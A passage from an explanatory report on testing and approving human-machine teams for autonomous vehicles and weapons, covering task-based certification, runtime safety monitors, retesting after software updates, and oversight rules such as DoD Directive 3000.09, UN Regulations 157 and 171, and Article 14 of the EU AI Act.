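The checks needed before approval depend on the operator's role. When the operator is in the loop, the Department of Defense's guidebook recommends that testers focus on whether the display conveys the machine's recommendation well enough for the operator to make an informed decision. When the operator is on the loop, tests should include whether the machine can detect anomalies and raise an alert, and whether the operator can respond. When the operator is out of the loop, testers should check that the machine works reliably and stays within the intent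 of the person who sent it.

The advice for operators on the loop is incomplete, because a test of how people respond to alerts would miss failures that come without a useful alert. The Tempe car and the Volvos on the Swedish test track both failed this way. Testers of the supply vehicle's supervised mode should stage failures both with and without alerts, and report the two sets of results separately.

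Out-of-the-loop operation also depends on a dispatcher at the depot, who decides that the weather is good enough, loads the vehicle and sends it off. If the dispatcher has come to believe after a hundred safe trips that light fog doesn't matter, the vehicle may start outside its limits, however well it drives within them. Testers can give dispatchers realistic weather reports, some describing conditions just beyond the limit, and count how many trips they wrongly approve.

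The guidebook suggests measuring teams under different amounts of stress, workload and fatigue. It also states that its methods assume human responses are predictable enough to generalise, an assumption that may not hold in stressful or changing conditions. Tools for setting standards of human performance are planned for a future edition. Test teams can therefore use the guidebook as a list of questions, but will have to set most of the pass marks themselves.

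Testers then repeat a few important cases live, including some near the proposed limit. The machine's design can make this difficult. On the XQ-58A, Bowers and Thomas found that nobody could easily change the altitude and speed at which the aircraft switched the network off, so the crew would have had to push the aircraft to its real limits to test that protection in flight. If engineers can temporarily lower the supply vehicle's speed cut-off from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, testers can check that the cut-off works and see how operators react at a speed where a failure does little harm.

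### Approving one task at a time

The guidebook recommends task-based certification, in which officials approve a machine for particular tasks rather than as a whole. They approve each task once the machine has performed it acceptably, and add others as evidence accumulates. Human training often works this way. For example, a newly qualified pilot may be allowed to fly alone in good weather but not yet in cloud.

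The supply vehicle's first approval might cover supervised driving on dry gravel in daylight, with one vehicle per operator. Testers would break the trip into parts, such as leaving the depot, passing obstacles and handing over at the ford, and set a measure and a pass mark for each. A later approval could add damp gravel or a second vehicle, but not both until someone had tested them together.

Approval by task has weaknesses. Officials may disagree about what counts as good performance in a task that requires judgement. Separate approvals for gravel and for the ford do not cover the change of level between them unless testers include that change as a separate task. An approval that names only the machine's tasks is also incomplete. It should state the operator's training, display, workload and recent experience when the team passed.

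The last condition could be a recency rule. For instance, operators might be allowed to supervise the vehicle only if they had handled a failure in the simulator during the past three months. Manzey's capsule experiment gives some support for such practice, but only over a couple of hours, so the right interval is unknown. Testers could estimate it by staging a failure one, three and six months after the practice session, with different operators at each interval.

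### Too many combinations

One possible objection to establishing a boundary by testing is that there are too many combinations of conditions. Suppose ten conditions matter, including light, rain, slope, radio strength and hours on shift, and each has three settings. That makes 59,049 combinations, or 354,294 cases if each combination has six kinds of transition. Testing every case once for one minute would take about 5,900 hours, and a single result per case would reveal very little about operators who vary.

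Although the objection is right about exhaustive testing, officials can reduce the number of cases by approving fewer combinations of conditions. If the first approval fixes six of the ten conditions at one setting and allows two settings for each of the other four, only 16 combinations remain, or 96 cases with the transitions. Testers can simulate all of them and choose the worst for trials with operators.

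This works only if the vehicle stays inside those conditions. In runtime assurance, separate software monitors a system as it operates and switches it to a safe action when it approaches a limit. The supply vehicle's monitor might measure visibility and stop the vehicle before the fog becomes too thick, so testers would not have to show how a team would perform in fog that thick.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) combines such monitors with staged testing. It addresses a "trust gap" in which engineers have not tested a system enough to trust it, and don't trust it enough to test it further. Testing moves from simple simulation to detailed simulation, then to the real processor, real hardware, robots that mimic a spacecraft's motion, and finally orbit. The system must meet set criteria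 before each move.

At every stage the software's decisions have to affect what happens next. Traditional tests often feed software recorded data, which can show that a program runs but not where its choices would lead. Recordings are limited in the same way for testing operators, because someone who watches one and says when they would have taken over never has to deal with the results of taking over badly.

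Hobbs and colleagues' case study is a neural network that turned a spacecraft to point in a chosen direction. Engineers can manage the risks of a pointing error, such as badly aimed solar panels, more easily than those of an error that moves the spacecraft towards another one. Starting with tasks in which mistakes are recoverable is also sensible for a supply vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues leave collaboration with people to future work, so their framework supports staged approval of the machine but not yet of the team.

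If a monitor responds to thickening fog by handing over the steering, the operator has to take over in the conditions where a takeover is hardest. If some operators need 11 seconds to take over, the monitor must act at least 11 seconds before the vehicle leaves its limits, and it may not be able to predict this that far ahead. Stopping is often safer than handing over for a slow vehicle on an empty track, but it may not be for an aircraft or a car in the middle lane.

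False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose the vehicle makes 1,000 trips and meets thick fog on 50. A monitor that correctly stops 98 percent of the foggy trips and wrongly stops 5 percent of the clear ones will make about 97 stops, roughly half of them unnecessary. Depot staff will want to switch the monitor off or delay its stops, as Uber delayed its emergency braking. Testers should therefore count unnecessary interventions as carefully as missed ones, and observe how operators respond after a week of false alarms.

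Engineers must also test the monitor, and the guidebook acknowledges that it is hard to define a safe region with many dimensions and check it in real time. No sensor reliably detects when an operator has begun to trust the vehicle too much, although visibility and speed are easy to measure and a log can record the operator's hours at the screen. Runtime limits greatly reduce the number of physical conditions to test, but testers still need to study experienced operators in the conditions that remain.

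### Monitoring after approval

Officials should decide before release what evidence would lead them to tighten the limit. Suppose the depot in the 180-metre warning example records every takeover. Among 300 takeovers, on average one or two would be late if the operators perform like the new ones, and about nine if they perform like the experienced ones.

If the depot lowered the speed after five late takeovers in 300, it would do so wrongly for the first group about 2 percent of the time and correctly for the second about 94 percent of the time. The depot can therefore detect this change from ordinary records, without staging tests. A silent failure produces no takeover request to time, so the depot still needs to seed occasional failures to test supervision.

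### Retesting after an update

A software update can invalidate an approval even if it improves the machine. Operators who have worked with the supply vehicle for a year may have learned to watch for its errors in judging shadows and ignore everything else. If an update fixes that fault but makes the vehicle worse at judging water, they will be watching for the wrong errors. New operators have no such habits, so a retest should include people who know the old version well.

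How much testers need to repeat depends on what has changed in the team, which may differ from what has changed in the code.

| Change | Sensible retest |
|---|---|
| Faster route calculation, same behaviour | Automated tests and simulation |
| Better obstacle detection | Simulation, then experienced operators with the new kinds of error |
| Planned path removed from the display | Operators, even though the driving software is the same |
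| New rule for returning control | Handovers at every level, with the whole team |
| Second vehicle for each operator | Workload and missed failures, with no change to the machine |
| New contractor supplies the operators | A sample of the new operators |

The US Department of Defense has a formal rule on retesting weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive applies to weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and to semi-autonomous weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. If an autonomous weapon falls under the directive's review process, senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding.

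The guidebook reproduces the directive's testing rules. After initial operational testing, any further change requires checks that critical safety features still work. Testers look for new operating states, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can require extra tests of each one. If a change affects how the system moves between states, the whole system may need operational testing again. A new rule for returning control to the operator could count as such a change.

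Its monitoring rule covers changes to the system's design and operational environment. It doesn't explicitly include operators who have come to trust the system too much, or a less experienced unit. A commander could treat these as changes in the operational environment, but the rule would be clearer if it listed them. The unarmed supply vehicle isn't covered at all, though the guidebook recommends following the same principles for every autonomous system.

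A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by yearly reviews, according to *Defining Autonomy* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published on 24 July, still treated the update as pending. It is unconfirmed whether the department has since issued one, so the January 2023 version is the latest publicly confirmed.

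The dispute over the update affects what testers would count as the system. CSIS argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike should count as a weapon system. If it did, testing would have to cover the people who read the software's output as well as those who control the drone. Just Security favours tighter definitions over a complete rewrite, because people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

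Pressure for speed could also reduce retesting. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it directs officials to grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and it bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the memorandum was reissued in November, so some details may have changed.

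Time-limited approval suits staged testing because the approval ends unless someone produces new evidence. The ban on repeated reviews saves effort when the earlier tests covered the same kind of team. But if specialists tested the equipment and a unit with two weeks' training then receives it, reviewers would need to treat the difference in operators as a material change, even though the machine and its use are the same.

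Responsibility for testing is also moving. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects the Pentagon's central office for unmanned systems to handle developmental testing and a separate task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. The central office might then test only the machine and leave testing with operators to the task force, by which time the display and handover rules would be hard to change, a difficulty the XQ-58A team also had.

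### Rules for cars and high-risk AI

Civil rules mostly regulate the features that should help a person take over or supervise. Two United Nations vehicle regulations cover different levels of autonomy. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives and the person must respond when it signals them to take over. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers assisted driving, in which the person supervises throughout.

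| Rule | Main requirements for the human role | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Car checks that the driver is available, requests takeovers and stops itself if nobody responds | No required success rate among ordinary drivers |
| UN Regulation 171 | Car monitors the driver's engagement and escalates its warnings; maker reports on safety in use | No required success rate among ordinary drivers |
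| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | No prescribed test of whether they do |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Realistic testing before fielding, further tests after changes | Yes, through operational testing |

Under Regulation 157, a car normally waits at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it begins to stop itself. If drivers were like the invented operators above, about 0.3 percent of new ones and 1.8 percent of experienced ones would need more than ten seconds. The automatic stop is a valuable safeguard because it doesn't depend on a correct estimate of how long the slowest driver takes. The car also checks for signs that the driver is awake and present, such as blinking or head movements, but these only show that the driver could respond and not whether they understand the road ahead.

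The approval tests for Regulation 157 check how the car behaves in difficult traffic. To decide which collisions the car should be able to avoid, the regulation's guidance uses a mathematical model of a competent, careful driver who starts braking a little over a second after a danger appears. This is a reasonable standard for the machine's driving, but it gives no information about takeovers, because the modelled driver has been driving all along and never becomes complacent.

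Regulation 171 covers a harder supervisory problem, because the driver has to notice silent failures. It requires manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse and not to mislead buyers about what the system can do. Manufacturers can submit studies of drivers as evidence, but a car can meet the monitoring requirements without a trial of owners who have used it for a year. Drivers can look attentive and still crash, as they did on Volvo's test track, so the duty to report on safety in use is especially useful because it could reveal problems that a new car's approval tests missed.

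Operational testing under the US directive comes closest to a test of the whole team. US law defines it as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether a weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users. In that respect it resembles the nuclear industry's validation with trained crews. The law sets no minimum for how long those users must have worked with the weapon before the test, so a test with newly trained soldiers could meet the legal definition and still fail to detect excess trust.

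Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output, decide not to use the system, and override or stop it. Other articles require providers to test their systems, and require organisations that use the systems to assign trained, competent overseers. None of these articles prescribes an experiment to measure how many of a system's errors its overseers catch.

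These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The Act exempts purely military systems, and cars have their own approval rules, so Article 14 would not apply directly to an army's supply vehicle or to Tesla's Autopilot.

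Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that instructions do not prevent this bias, so a provider that wants to show effective oversight needs more than a paragraph in the manual. It would do better to plant wrong outputs among correct ones, give them to people who have used the system for months, and report how many of the wrong ones they catch.
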